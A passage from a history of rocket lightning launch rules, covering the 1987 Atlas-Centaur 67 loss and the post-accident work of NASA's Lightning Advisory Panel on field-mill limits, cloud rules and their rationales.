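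Apollo barely tested the estimate. The National Weather Service's *Apollo Program Weather Support* records no weather scrubs in the programme and only one delay, to Apollo 14 in January 1971. That flight launched under broken cloud at 4,000 and 8,000 feet, with rain showers in several directions. The other four flights after Apollo 12 had only scattered low cloud or high cloud at launch, so the new rules would rarely have mattered.

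## Atlas-Centaur 67 in 1987: a rocket lost although rules existed

Seventeen years after NASA wrote its four rules, it lost a rocket to triggered lightning. At 4:22 p.m. on 26 March 1987, the uncrewed Atlas-Centaur 67 (AC-67) lifted off from Cape Canaveral in the rain with a communications satellite for the US Navy. About 48 seconds later it triggered a lightning flash, swung off course and broke up. The rocket had cost $78 million and the satellite $83 million.

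According to *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*, part of an Air Force history of the launch site, the satellite reached the Cape in April 1986 and was due to fly that December. The failure of a Delta rocket in May sent it into storage, and another satellite of the same series then took its place in the schedule. After eleven months, one more day would have added little to the delay. NASA had also lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, and was telling the public that it now took a conservative approach to safety.

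### The weather and the field readings

*The interaction of lightning with airborne vehicles* (Uman and Rakov, 2003) describes the weather that afternoon, drawing on the official accident report. A broad mass of cloud covered most of Florida. A nearly stationary cold front lay across the north of the state, well away from the Cape, while a weak squall line moved in from the Gulf of Mexico. The squall line produced a lot of lightning throughout the day, nearly all of it well to the west. At the launch site, heavy rain was falling and there were cloud layers between 8,000 and 20,000 feet (2.4 and 6.1 km). The freezing level was at 14,400 feet (4.4 km), so the upper part of the cloud was cold enough for ice, as it had been for Apollo 12.

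Four days after the launch, Jon Busse, the NASA official who led the investigation, told reporters that instruments had recorded a ground strike 17.8 miles (29 km) from the pad 16 minutes before liftoff, and nothing within 5 miles. Uman and Rakov's later review reports closer lightning. In the last 42 minutes before liftoff, it lists a ground strike within 10 nautical miles of the pad, though none within 5 (9 km). There was apparently also a discharge inside the clouds about two minutes before liftoff. The space center's detectors missed it, and Martin Uman, a lightning researcher at the University of Florida, learned of it only because journalists at the launch told him afterwards. Its position is unknown, but if it was within 5 miles of the pad, the launch broke even the simplest of the lightning rules.

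The electric field at the ground was a much clearer warning. In April 1987 the news agency UPI reported newly released NASA readings from a sensor near the pad. The field was −8,207 V/m two minutes before liftoff and −7,360 V/m at liftoff. Both readings were close to the limit of about 10,000 V/m that corona discharge places on the field over land. A reading of −1,000 V/m was enough to delay a Space Shuttle. Uman told UPI that the data pointed to a very highly charged cloud overhead.

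### Who advised and who decided

Air Force forecasters advised on the weather, and NASA's launch director, James Womack, made the launch decision. The fullest account of that decision is The Space Review's retrospective article *Weather and launch failures*, which gives no sources for its details.

The team had trouble getting data, largely because of the weather. An aircraft was supposed to scout the clouds, but the weather at its base was too bad for it to take off. Helicopters were supposed to report how close the lightning was to the pad, but lightning forced them to leave. Passing aircraft sent conflicting reports, and some suggested that the flight path was reasonably clear of thunderstorms. According to the article, launch teams at the time tended to collect data until they had an answer they liked. Finally the Air Force meteorologist said, "Okay, I'm go if you are."

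The weather officer had no vote on whether to launch and only had to state whether the weather met the required conditions, which this remark did not do. The article argues that, coming from someone in that position, it meant "I don't know". Under the approach that the Lightning Advisory Panel later called "Prove It's Safe", not knowing is a reason to hold the countdown, but in 1987 the remark was treated as permission to launch.

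The launch team was split among several locations, which made a misunderstanding more likely. Air Force leaders were in the range control center, NASA's rocket and satellite staff were in the blockhouse and the telemetry center, and the forecasters were in the weather station. It was also unclear who was in charge. The Navy would use the satellite, the Air Force had bought it, and NASA had bought the rocket on the Air Force's behalf. General Dynamics, the rocket's manufacturer, was presenting the launch as a commercial effort under its own control.

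The Space Review contrasts this with an earlier Atlas launch attempt at Vandenberg in California, where the Air Force meteorologist sat in the control room. A weather balloon released three hours before liftoff had found acceptable winds at altitude. The meteorologist sketched for the test director how the winds were about to change and advised releasing an optional last balloon. Others on the team protested that they already had enough data. The result came back 15 minutes before the planned liftoff and showed winds 18 percent above what the rocket could withstand. This is only one case, told by a writer who clearly admires it. Still, the meteorologist at Vandenberg could make a specific argument face to face, while the one at the Cape was in another building.

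According to Stars and Stripes' *Weather blamed for rocket's loss* (1987), the forecasters gave their approval four minutes before the engines fired, and Busse said that no one in the Air Force or NASA argued against launching. After the accident, General Dynamics' launch conductor reportedly walked out of the blockhouse, looked at the sky and asked, "What? I launched into this?"

### From the flash to the breakup

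When the lightning began, AC-67 was inside the cloud at about 12,000 feet (3.6 km). The air there was 4 °C, so the rocket had not yet reached the freezing level. The radar echo around it was only 10 dBZ, while thunderclouds in the area usually returned about 40 dBZ, which is a thousand times stronger. A forecaster checking the flight path for thunderstorms would have seen nothing like one at that spot.

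Uman and Rakov estimate that the rocket, which was about 40 m long, strengthened the field at its nose by a factor of 30 to 50. They therefore conclude that the air there needed a surrounding field of 50 to 80 kV/m to break down. Fields that strong are common in thunderclouds but surprising in a cloud with such a weak echo.

The exhaust may explain part of it, because their estimate uses only the rocket's length. If a conductor in free flight behaves like a grounded wire of half its length, Bazelyan and Raizer's formula for leader growth implies that the bare rocket needs a field of about 61 kV/m, in the middle of Uman and Rakov's range. If conducting exhaust tripled the total length to 120 m, the required field would fall to about 32 kV/m. Nobody measured the field inside the cloud, so we can't tell which figure is closer.

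Television cameras recorded one flash with at least four strokes to the ground. The first two followed the same channel, and the third and fourth each made a new one. The space center's lightning locating system used the first stroke's magnetic signal to estimate its peak current at about 20,000 amperes.

A microphone in the nose cone picked up a loud noise, the battery voltages fluctuated, and about 40 percent of the measurements the rocket was transmitting became abnormal. The fatal damage was to the digital computer unit, the guidance computer on the Centaur upper stage, which was also steering the Atlas stage below.

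*The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* (Christian, Mazur and colleagues, 1989), a journal paper based on the investigation, describes what happened next. The lightning current apparently induced a brief surge in the computer's wiring, which changed the contents of one memory location. The computer used that location to calculate yaw commands, which swivel the Atlas engines to turn the rocket left or right. It now sent a "hardover" command, which swung the engines as far to one side as they could go. The rocket turned until the air struck it at a steep angle instead of nose-on, and at that speed the sideways force was more than its structure could bear.

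All transmissions from the rocket stopped 52 seconds after liftoff. At about 70 seconds the range safety officer, who is responsible for keeping a failing rocket away from populated areas, sent the command to destroy it. The rocket was breaking up by then, and The Space Review reports that it never received the command. The article also places the hard turn at 59 seconds, which can't be right if transmissions stopped at 52.

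The Saturn V's check for implausible readings, which had helped Apollo 12, would not necessarily have saved AC-67. A computer can discard a false sensor reading, which lasts for one cycle, but on AC-67 the false value was in the computer's own memory, and the computer used it to work out where to steer.

### What the wreckage showed

At first, lightning was only the main suspected cause. In the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*, Busse cautioned that the interference could also have come from static charge on the rocket or from some other source. NASA had also considered static electricity after Apollo 12, but this time investigators could examine the vehicle.

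Salvage crews recovered large parts of the nose cone from the Atlantic. NASA spokesman Hugh Harris said that nine areas on it showed damage consistent with lightning, mostly scorch marks. This led to reports that up to nine bolts had hit the rocket. The board later counted ten signs of lightning damage in the debris and attributed them all to a single flash. A single flash often leaves a line of burns on an aircraft because its point of attachment shifts as the aircraft moves.

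In April, crews also found the computer just off the coast, sealed and intact. Engineers hoped to learn from its memory why it had sent the false command. On 11 May Busse announced that a voltage surge had altered a single word in that memory. This is strong evidence that the surge caused the failure, because the altered word belonged to the yaw calculation and the rocket had failed by yawing. A structural failure or a jammed engine could also have pushed the rocket off course, but neither would explain the altered word.

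How the surge reached the computer is less certain, and Christian and colleagues' "apparently" is fair. NASA's engineering guide *Design Considerations for Lightning Strike Survivability* attributes the false command to arcing. When lightning current meets a part of the vehicle that resists its flow, a large voltage builds up across that part and the current can jump across it. Fibreglass honeycomb, which does not carry current away as Apollo's metal skin did, covered the front 6 to 7 m of AC-67. The guide recommends all-metal nose cones because a closed metal shell shields the electronics inside.

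### Was the launch within the rules?

In the first days after the failure, everyone responsible said the launch had followed the rules. Womack and other launch officials said the weather had met all the constraints, according to Stars and Stripes' *Panel to review latest rocket failure* (1987), and the head of NASA's Atlas-Centaur office said they had not thought they were taking a risk. Busse also said that, as far as he knew, the team had violated no restriction, but he said so the day before his full board first met at the Cape. All of these statements relied on there having been no lightning within 5 miles.

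Six weeks later, Busse had changed his mind. He said the launch had violated NASA's own rules, and that a team rigorously following the existing criteria would not have launched. Many signs during the day had indicated unfavourable weather, and the forecasters had the data to make the right decision. As he put it, the Air Force made a bad call on the weather and NASA missed it.

The Space Review lists the weather rules that applied. Set against the conditions that day, they show where the problem was:

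| Atlas-Centaur rule in 1987 | Conditions on 26 March |
|---|---|
| Do not launch through a thunderstorm or within 3 miles (5 km) of one | Conflicting reports from aircraft |
| Do not launch within 3 miles of observed lightning (5 miles, according to NASA officials) | No ground strike within 5 nautical miles in the last 42 minutes |
| Do not launch through cloud 5,000 feet (1,500 m) thick if any part of it reaches freezing | Layers between 8,000 and 20,000 feet, with freezing at 14,400 feet |
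| No limit on the electric field at the ground | 7,360 V/m at liftoff |

The third rule should have stopped the countdown. If the cloud was continuous, it was 12,000 feet thick, more than twice the limit, and the freezing level ran through the middle of it. The only possible defence is that there were several layers with clear air between them. Even then, the altitude range above the freezing level was 5,600 feet deep, so the clear air would have had to be in just the right place. The team had no good way to show that it was, because the aircraft that might have checked never took off.

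*The Cape* words the investigation's conclusion slightly differently, quoting the finding that there was "no convincing evidence" that the launch crew had met an important criterion, the avoidance of potential electrical hazards. This is weaker than saying that the crew broke a rule, because it means only that they had not shown they were complying. For a launch commit criterion, the two have the same practical effect. The early statements had treated the absence of a recorded strike as enough.

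The rules were broken, and the first press reports were wrong because they repeated what officials sincerely believed. This raises the question of how a launch director and the head of a rocket programme could overlook one of a handful of weather rules.

### A cloud rule and its forgotten purpose

The Space Review explains that the limit on thick, freezing cloud was meant to prevent a high-voltage discharge that could damage the rocket's electronics. The 1970 rule on thick cloud layers addressed the same concern.

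By 1987, NASA does not seem to have thought of the cloud rule as protection against electrical discharge. When UPI asked about the field readings, Harris insisted that the "only electrical constraint" in the Atlas-Centaur programme was the one on lightning within 5 miles. He was wrong if the cloud rule was also meant to guard against discharge. He was speaking for the agency some time after the accident, when the readings were already under public scrutiny and NASA had good reason to check. Womack and Busse also cited the 5-mile limit when they defended the launch, and neither is quoted on the thickness of the cloud.

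This is good evidence that NASA's public account no longer reflected the rule's purpose, but it is only suggestive about the people who made the decision. They may have known what the rule was for and persuaded themselves that the cloud was thin enough or broken enough. They may have misunderstood its purpose, since a limit on thickness and freezing temperature, with no reference to electricity, is easy to mistake for a precaution against ice. Or they may have stopped thinking about electrical danger once they heard that there was no lightning nearby. The board's finding that nobody objected fits all three explanations, but it fits least well with a team that understood the rule and was watching a field of 8,000 V/m.

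Just after the accident, Uman declined to criticise NASA, pointing out that some rain clouds are perfectly safe to fly through and that the space center had enough instruments to tell which. After seeing the field readings, he was much harsher, saying "they just forgot about lessons from the past." He blamed the training of the Air Force forecasters, who moved to new posts every couple of years and, he said, took no courses in atmospheric electricity.

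Frequent moves would make it hard to keep knowledge that was mainly in people's memories. The science was publicly available, since NASA had published the Apollo 12 inquiry in 1970. But a forecaster who arrived in 1985 would have received a list of limits and had to look elsewhere for the reasons.

### How the rules had drifted apart

NASA had written the 1970 rules for the Saturn V, which last flew in the 1970s. Some of them clearly carried over to Atlas-Centaur. The rule on thick cloud layers had become stricter, with the limit falling from 6,000 to 5,000 feet, while the required distance from a thunderstorm had shrunk from 5 miles to 3. The Space Review's list does not include the 1970 limits on tall cumulus or on the clouds of fronts and squall lines. NASA had either dropped them for this rocket or never applied them to it. The squall-line rule might also have been useful on 26 March,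 although it is hard to say how much of the cloud over the pad belonged to the squall line over the Gulf.

The Shuttle had its own criteria, which included the limit on the electric field at the ground. Physics did not justify this difference. A field more than seven times the Shuttle's limit was plainly relevant to a 40 m rocket too, even though it made sense to require a wider margin for the Shuttle, which was larger and carried a crew.

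The difference probably has more to do with how the instruments were introduced. Roeder and McNamara explain that between 1973 and 1975 NASA used special weather sensors for prominent missions and those with short launch windows, such as the Skylab space station and the Viking Mars probes. Some of the sensors later became permanent, including the network of field mills around the launch pads. The field readings were therefore available to everyone at the Cape by 1987, but each programme had to decide whether to include them in its rules, and Atlas-Centaur had not included them.

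*Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements*, a chapter from a National Academies expert panel's review of weather support for the space programme, found that before late 1987 no office coordinated weather research and operational needs. The panel thought luck had encouraged this lack of coordination. Rockets spend only a few minutes in the weather on each launch, and NASA had generally chosen good days, so all its flights together amounted to a few days of exposure. That was too little to reveal a rare hazard, and people had come to believe that weather was secondary.

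There had been three warnings before AC-67, two of them involving Atlas-Centaurs. In 1976 an earlier rocket in the series may have triggered a lightning strike during ascent. It lost good telemetry for about 30 seconds and then completed its mission. Roeder and McNamara write that apparently nobody investigated deeply whether it had triggered lightning, and NASA changed no rules. On another occasion, lightning near the pad disturbed several components of an Atlas-Centaur that was waiting to launch. The third warning came on 24 February 1987, a month before AC-67, when NASA astronauts flying a T-38 jet through layered winter cloud in California triggered lightning. An aircraft that small should have needed a stronger electric field to trigger lightning than an Atlas-Centaur would.

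The Atlas-Centaur rules set no limit on the electric field, so a reading of −8,207 V/m had no formal consequence. The weather officer's task was to report on the listed conditions, which did not include the field. Someone could still have spoken up. Walter Kapryan, who had launched Apollo 12 into a front in 1969, called the decision to launch AC-67 poor judgment and said that following the rules sometimes takes common sense. The criticism is fair, but Kapryan's own launch shows that common sense doesn't help much when people don't know what to worry about.

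A written limit would have been better, but the Shuttle's experience suggests that it might not have been enough. According to the National Academies panel, launch directors had waived an average of two launch criteria per Shuttle flight up to that time. The panel suspected that poor data was one cause. A rule is easier to waive when nobody knows how dangerous a marginal condition is.

### Ignored rules or inadequate ones?

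The Space Review argues that AC-67 failed because people ignored the rules, and that most observers missed this when they responded by making the rules stricter. *Rationales for the Lightning Flight-Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2010), written by scientists who later advised on the rules, instead describes the simple rules of the mid-twentieth century as inadequate.

The Space Review is right that the team would have saved this rocket by applying a rule it already had, which forbade the launch. Busse said much the same in May 1987. A longer list of limits would not have helped if the weather officer could still answer "I'm go if you are" and the launch team could still accept that as a yes.

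But the rule was also a poor one, because people could so easily overlook it. It referred to the thickness of a cloud, which the team could not measure well that afternoon, and left out the electric field at the ground, which they could. Nothing in the rule indicated its purpose, so nobody had a reason to connect it with the field readings. No one had decided what to do when evidence was missing or contradictory. The board seems to have found fault with both the people and the rules, since it blamed those who made the decision and also recommended that NASA and the Air Force rewrite their directives to clarify the duties of weather officers and launch directors.

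The board also wanted future Atlas rockets to be better protected against lightning, which NASA had judged impractical for Apollo. NASA's design guide lists the measures that followed. Engineers should twist signal wires together so that the voltages induced in them cancel out, enclose them in copper braid, and connect the braid to the rocket's structure at both ends. They should also add shielding to memory devices, because it is hard to predict how much of a lightning pulse will get through at the corners of a metal structure. The guide reports that lightning had not affected the later Atlas II in flight, and credits these changes. But the launch rules had also become much stricter by then, so the shielding may never have been tested in flight.

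The rocket and satellite together cost $161 million. Roeder and McNamara later estimated that a scrub costs between $150,000 and a little over $1 million, depending on the rocket. Even without adjusting for inflation, NASA and the Air Force could have paid for at least 150 scrubs, and perhaps a thousand, with what they lost on AC-67.

The next satellite in the series was due to launch in July 1987. An unrelated accident on the same pad, in which a falling work platform ruptured the Centaur's hydrogen tank, helped delay it by more than two years. It flew on 25 September 1989, after the launch team extended the last countdown hold by 44 minutes to wait for the weather.

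## The expert panel and the rewriting of the rules after 1987

After the loss of Atlas-Centaur 67, several studies and working groups proposed new lightning rules to NASA and the Air Force, but the proposals sometimes conflicted. Roeder and McNamara write that NASA Headquarters and the 45th Weather Squadron therefore formed a Peer Review Committee of experts to advise them. This committee became the Lightning Advisory Panel. The panel's members later gave much of the credit to John Madura, who commanded the squadron after the accident. According to Willett and colleagues, he managed the weather office at Kennedy Space Center from 1993 until his death in 2014 and sponsored work on the rules throughout.

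One group, the Heritage Committee, reviewed what scientists knew about triggered lightning, examined the existing rules and instruments, and proposed new rules, explaining its reasons. Its report came out in August 1988, and NASA and the Air Force substantially revised the rules that year.

### The 1988 review and its warning about caution

NASA had also paid the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, for a broader review of its weather support. The council assembled a panel of seven, chaired by Charles Hosler of Pennsylvania State University. One member, Philip Krider, would also chair the Lightning Advisory Panel. Hosler's panel visited Kennedy Space Center in the late summer of 1987, and the council published the findings as *Meteorological Support for Space Operations* (1988).

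Part of the problem was that different organisations supplied NASA's forecasters: the Air Force at Kennedy, a civilian agency at Johnson Space Center in Houston, and a private firm at NASA's range in Virginia. An internal NASA panel had recommended a central weather office in October 1986, five months before Atlas-Centaur 67 flew. NASA set one up only after the Research Council's panel had formed, and appointed a director in December 1987. The Research Council's panel insisted that the office needed its own budget and real control over research spending.

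The panel's first recommendation was to measure how the danger to a rocket changes with each weather variable, and to base the rules on those measurements. In 1987 the Cape had the largest network of field mills in the world, but nobody had reliable figures for how strong the electric field inside a cloud must be for a rocket to trigger lightning. The panel wanted to know how the chance of triggering lightning falls with distance from a storm, and it wanted aircraft to measure fields aloft.

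Until those figures existed, NASA was adding extra safety margins, which worried the National Academies panel. The panel thought NASA's managers might have become so cautious that almost any cloud overhead could delay a launch. The new Shuttle rules effectively prevented a launch or landing if any cloud produced by a thunderstorm was nearby. The panel feared that if the rules left too few chances to launch, the launch director would have to waive them.

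This is a good argument, and it is about safety as much as cost, since waivers were already routine. A strict rule that launch directors waive whenever the schedule gets tight may protect a rocket less than a moderate rule they always obey, because each waiver returns the decision to someone under pressure to launch.

### What the new rules added

The four rules of 1970 described clouds by type, height, thickness and distance. The most important addition was a limit on the electric field. The Heritage Committee proposed 1,000 V/m, measured at the ground within 5 nautical miles (9 km) of the pad during the 15 minutes before launch. Two minutes before Atlas-Centaur 67 lifted off, the reading had been eight times the proposed limit.

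By the early 1990s, the limit for cumulus clouds had changed from a height of 10,000 feet (3,000 m) to the +5 °C level, so a rocket could not fly through a cumulus cloud whose top reached air colder than that. This was a better rule because the limit now moved with the freezing level, but it was not always stricter. On the afternoon of the 1987 accident, the +5 °C level was at roughly 11,400 feet, higher than the old limit.

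The 1970 rules let a rocket pass closer to a storm's anvil cloud than to the storm itself. Under the stricter approach that followed, the launch team had to treat an attached anvil as part of the storm that produced it, even if it stretched far downwind.

The margins were wide because nobody could measure the electric field inside a cloud on launch day, so the limits had to allow for errors in both the physics and the observations. The +5 °C limit, for example, was meant to avoid cloud containing ice, for which 0 °C would have been the natural limit. On the day of the accident, the extra five degrees amounted to about 3,000 feet (900 m) of cloud depth. Research flights later allowed NASA to move the limit to −5 °C.

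Roeder and McNamara say that the formation of the Lightning Advisory Panel led to the 1988 revision, but Willett and colleagues write in their 2010 rationales that some of these limits, including several of the Heritage Committee's, are older than the panel. The panel inherited them and decided to keep them.

Changes in how people applied the rules may have mattered more than any new limit. According to the same 2010 document, the early rules were inadequate, but poor evaluation and training were more to blame for the 1987 accident. The launch team had no radar or aircraft data on the cloud along the flight path, so it estimated the cloud's thickness and temperature from a weather balloon, which required several risky assumptions. When the estimate didn't prove a violation, the team treated the weather as acceptable. The requirement for "clear and convincing evidence" of safety is a direct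 response to that reasoning.

By 2006 a launch weather team had up to eight people. They all had to agree that no rule was violated, and one member's doubt counted as a violation. One officer spoke for all of them to the launch director. Each weather officer needed 21 days of full-time training, a written test, an assessment by someone other than the trainer, and recertification every year. The training addressed Martin Uman's complaint about what forecasters knew in 1987, and limited some of the damage from their frequent moves.

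### Who sat on the panel

The panel has had between seven and nine members, nearly all of them specialists in atmospheric electricity or cloud physics. Roeder and McNamara list the membership in 2006, and the 2016 rationales name the members at that time:

| Member | Affiliation in 2006 | Affiliation in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Krider (chair) | University of Arizona | University of Arizona |
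| Hugh Christian | NASA Marshall Space Flight Center | University of Alabama in Huntsville |
| James Dye | National Center for Atmospheric Research (retired) | National Center for Atmospheric Research |
| Richard Walterscheid | Aerospace Corporation | Aerospace Corporation |
| John Willett | Consultant, formerly Air Force Research Laboratory | Air Force Research Laboratory (retired) |
| David Rust | National Severe Storms Laboratory | Not a member |
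| H. C. Koons | Aerospace Corporation (died 2005) | |
| Paul O'Brien | Not a member | Aerospace Corporation |
| Maribeth Stolzenburg | Not a member | University of Mississippi |
| Kenneth Cummins | Not a member | University of Arizona |
| Francis Merceret | Not a member | Kennedy Space Center (retired) |

Some of them had worked on launches. Rust had advised on the launches of the two Viking spacecraft to Mars, according to *Helping with NASA's lightning issues*, a page from NSSL, the storms laboratory where he worked. He used field measurements from the ground and aircraft to judge the risk, and declared each launch "go" or "no-go". The later rules replaced his personal judgement with limits that a trained officer could apply without him.

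### How a rule changes

The panel recommends rules and cannot impose them. Eos' *Kenneth L. Cummins*, a biography of a later chair, credits the panel with establishing the criteria, which is true of the science and much of the wording but overstates its formal power. Roeder and McNamara describe the procedure as it stood in 2006:

1. Someone proposes a change to the panel, or the panel proposes one itself.
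2. The panel discusses it at length with the forecasters who would have to apply it, and makes a recommendation.
3. The weather units at the launch ranges decide whether to accept the recommendation.
4. A long list of organisations must agree, including the joint Air Force and NASA range safety panel, the commercial launch companies and the Navy's test unit at the Cape.
5. NASA, the Air Force wings that run the two main ranges, and Air Force Space Command give final approval.
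6. Weather officers train on the new rule and pass a test, and only then does it take effect.

An earlier paper by Roeder, Sardonia and colleagues, *Avoiding Triggered Lightning Threat to Space Launch from the Eastern Range* (1999), describes the same basic process, in which an inter-agency council reviewed the panel's recommendations and launch contractors had to approve changes.

Agreement on this scale keeps the rules the same for nearly all rockets, unlike in 1987, but it is slow, and even a one-word change goes back to the panel. In practice this gives the panel more power than its advisory status suggests, because the agencies can reject its recommendations but do not normally rewrite a rule without it. For NASA's own missions, the tailoring clause in its current standard, NASA (2023), lets a programme adapt the criteria with the approval of a NASA technical authority.

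Adding a rule has taken less evidence than loosening one. In 1996 a large wildfire burned near Vandenberg, and the range asked whether clouds that form over fires needed a rule. Anecdotal reports of lightning from such clouds were enough to produce one. A rocket may not fly through a cumulus cloud that is attached to a smoke plume, or that detached from one less than an hour earlier. Loosening a rule usually took measurements. This asymmetry is sensible when an overly strict rule delays a launch but an overly loose one can lead to the loss of a rocket. It also means that rules accumulate unless someone pays for the research needed to loosen or remove them.

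The panel has written no rule against flying through volcanic ash, because scientists do not understand well enough how the ash becomes charged or what it would do to a rocket. The 2016 rationales rely instead on the "Good Sense Rule", under which the weather team must report any hazard it sees, listed or not, and the launch director may hold the countdown. The panel included this rule because it accepted that its list might be incomplete.

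### The reasons behind one rule

For years, launch companies and range safety staff asked the panel where the rules came from. Roeder and McNamara say that the weather community had long wanted to write down the reasons but lacked the money and had more urgent work. The 2010 *Rationales* set out each rule and definition with a short explanation for launch teams and managers, and included appendices for readers who wanted the science. The 2016 edition updated it for the rules that the panel had recommended in August 2014.

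The parts of the rule on the electric field at the ground rest on very different amounts of evidence. In the 2010 version, a launch must wait 15 minutes after any reading within 5 nautical miles of the flight path reaches 1,000 V/m, unless an exception applies.

The case for having the rule at all is strong. It was the only rule based on a measurement of the electric field, which triggers lightning. Most of the other rules each cover one type of cloud, but a high field reading can reveal a hazard that nobody has identified, so the rule adds a second layer of protection. Willett and colleagues point out that if the 1987 team had taken the readings seriously, it would not have approved the weather.

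The 1,000 V/m figure also has a rough physical basis. Roeder and McNamara explain that the limits at the ground are below 5,000 V/m, the level they use for comparison, because screening weakens the field there. This justifies a limit well below 5,000 V/m, but not 1,000 V/m specifically.

The distance limit is short partly because a field mill has to be close enough to sample the cloud or air that the rocket will pass through. The rule measures this distance along the ground, and the charge may be several miles overhead. The specific figures of 5 nautical miles and 15 minutes come from the Heritage Committee, whose report gave no specific reason for either. Willett and colleagues call such limits "legacy" provisions and say that no one has run an experiment specifically to support them. The panel reviewed them repeatedly, found them consistent with what it knew, and believed they were safe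 and not too strict.

This frank admission is useful because a weather officer who reads it knows that the field limit has a physical purpose and that the 15 minutes is a convention. Someone who wants to improve the rule can start by examining the 15 minutes.

Forecasters at the Cape had noticed that on some summer mornings, just after sunrise, a field mill would exceed the limit with no significant cloud nearby. The high readings usually appeared at one mill at a time and faded within a few hours, which suggested a shallow layer of charge near the ground that could not threaten a rocket. A revision in 1993–94 had allowed launches at up to 1,500 V/m during "documented benign phenomena", but nobody had documented any. In early summer 1996, the sunrise effect threatened to scrub a Shuttle launch. It faded in time, but NASA paid for an experiment later that summer in which balloons carried field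 instruments up through the layer. The measurements confirmed that the layer was very shallow, and the sunrise effect became the first phenomenon on the list, which also came to include ground fog and smoke. Forecasters considered adding surf but left it off because the readings had never passed the limit, even with hurricane swells nearly 20 feet (6 m) high.

A general test later replaced the list. Readings between 1,000 and 1,500 V/m are acceptable if every cloud within 10 nautical miles either is transparent or has a top below the +5 °C level. A cloud that qualifies by its low top must also not have been part of a convective cloud with a top above the −10 °C level in the past three hours. Clouds that pass this test are not generating charge and cannot be holding much from earlier, so whatever is raising the reading must be close to the ground. The test is better than the list because it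 covers harmless causes that nobody has named yet, and because its conditions make the reason for it clear.

### Adoption for commercial launches

The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches and needed legally enforceable rules. In 2003 the three agencies reworded the criteria in a format that suited them all, without changing the content of the criteria. According to Willett and colleagues, the FAA adopted them in 2006 as Appendix G to part 417 of its regulations. *A History of the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Merceret, Willett and colleagues, 2010) records that by 2010 the panel was advising the FAA as well as NASA and the Air Force.

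A launch company may propose different criteria, but it must clearly and convincingly show that they are equally safe. The FAA may consult experts before it decides. The option to propose different criteria matters most for companies with small rockets, which probably trigger lightning only in stronger electric fields.

Putting the rules into law made them slower to update. Both editions of the *Rationales* note that the FAA was still using an earlier version than the one they explained. For one update, the FAA used a direct final rule, a short procedure for changes it expects nobody to oppose. It expected no objections because the changes would increase launch opportunities. Delays in adopting a looser rule reduce launch opportunities, and delays in adopting a stricter one let commercial rockets fly under a limit that the panel already considers too weak.

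The legal format also separated the rules from their reasons again, as in 1987. In 2010 the definitions in the rules contained explanations and examples. Federal regulations keep such material out of definitions, so the panel moved all of it into the *Rationales* for the 2014 version. This made the rules tidier, and the reasons are now at least in print and part of the same programme of work. But NASA warns in the 2023 standard that the written rationale may lag behind the rules because it takes so long to edit.

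### How independent was the panel?

Roeder and McNamara describe the panel as "intentionally independent" of launch operations. Its members did not run countdowns, and most worked at universities and national laboratories, where their careers did not depend on any particular launch. They also published their reasoning, including the weak parts, which let outsiders check it.

The panel members were less independent of the agencies that used their advice. NASA and the Air Force created the panel. NASA's safety office paid for the 2010 *Rationales* and reviewed the final draft, and Kennedy's weather office organised the meetings and arranged the contracts and grants. Christian worked for NASA in 2006, Willett had worked for an Air Force laboratory, and Merceret joined the panel after a career in the Kennedy weather office. The Aerospace Corporation published the Heritage report, supplied several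 members, and was one of the organisations that had to agree to any change.

The field is small, so the same people often produced the evidence and judged it. Before the first orbital launch from Kodiak Island in Alaska in 2001, Krider, the panel's chair, studied the electric field there. His study led to a new provision that lets a rocket pass as close as 3 nautical miles, instead of 5, to some isolated clouds formed by mountains if field readings are low. The Kodiak work also made the rules stricter by adding snow and soft hail to the signs of dangerous disturbed weather. A panel that simply gave its sponsors more launches would probably not have added this restriction.

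The sponsors, NASA and the Air Force, also had mixed interests. They wanted to launch on time, but they owned many of the rockets and payloads that lightning could destroy. They probably had the most influence over which questions the panel could answer, because any field experiment needed their funding.

### What the caution cost

Launch companies and other customers bore much of the cost of delays, and they complained to the squadron's weather officers. Roeder and McNamara report that the rules on anvils and thick cloud layers caused the most violations and the most questions from customers. Besides the direct cost of a scrub, they mention delays to later launches and the strain that repeated attempts put on people.

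By one estimate, the lightning rules scrubbed nearly 5 percent of launches and delayed 35 percent. The delay figure looks too high. It is close to the 1999 figure for all weather, so it may include delays that the lightning rules didn't cause. The scrub figure is more reliable. Before a major revision in 1998, the lightning rules scrubbed 4.7 percent of launches at the Cape and 5.4 percent at Vandenberg. These rates are similar even though the Cape has nearly the most thunderstorm activity in the United States and Vandenberg has some of the least, which suggests that many of the scrubs were due to clouds that were producing no lightning.

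The rule on thick cloud layers was the one most suspected of stopping launches unnecessarily, especially at Vandenberg. Roeder and McNamara considered it the most conservative rule, with a false alarm rate of up to 90 percent, meaning that up to nine in ten of the launches it stopped would have been safe.

The rule may still have been a good bargain. Suppose that a scrub costs $1 million, near the top of their range, and that a lost rocket and satellite cost $161 million, as in 1987. Ten scrubs cost $10 million and prevent one flight through a dangerous cloud, so the rule pays for itself if such a flight has more than about a 6 percent chance of destroying the rocket. If a scrub costs $150,000, the threshold is about 1 percent. Apollo 12 survived its lightning strikes and Atlas-Centaur 67 did not. Two flights are far too few to estimate the chance, but one loss in two hardly suggests that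 it is below 6 percent.

The cloud rules were worth having but could still be needlessly strict. The panel allowed an exception in a rule on electric fields aloft. If instruments showed that the field along the whole flight path was below a critical value, the launch team could disregard most of the cloud rules. By 2006 nobody had been able to use this exception. An aircraft would need many passes to cover the flight path, and the field can change within minutes, so the first readings would be out of date before the last ones came in. The aircraft would also have to leave the area before liftoff. A fleet might manage it but would cost too much, and requests for a remote sensor had produced nothing workable. Launch teams therefore still had to judge a cloud by its type, temperature and radar echo, and the only practical way to narrow the margins was to measure the field inside each kind of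 cloud on research flights.

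## Research flights into storm clouds: how measurements relaxed the anvil and debris cloud rules

In the 1970s, electric field readings from aircraft helped launch teams decide whether individual launches, such as those of the Viking missions, could go ahead. To change a rule, NASA needed readings from many clouds of the same type, and it began collecting them in 1990 in the Airborne Field Mill programme.

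### Flights around growing storms

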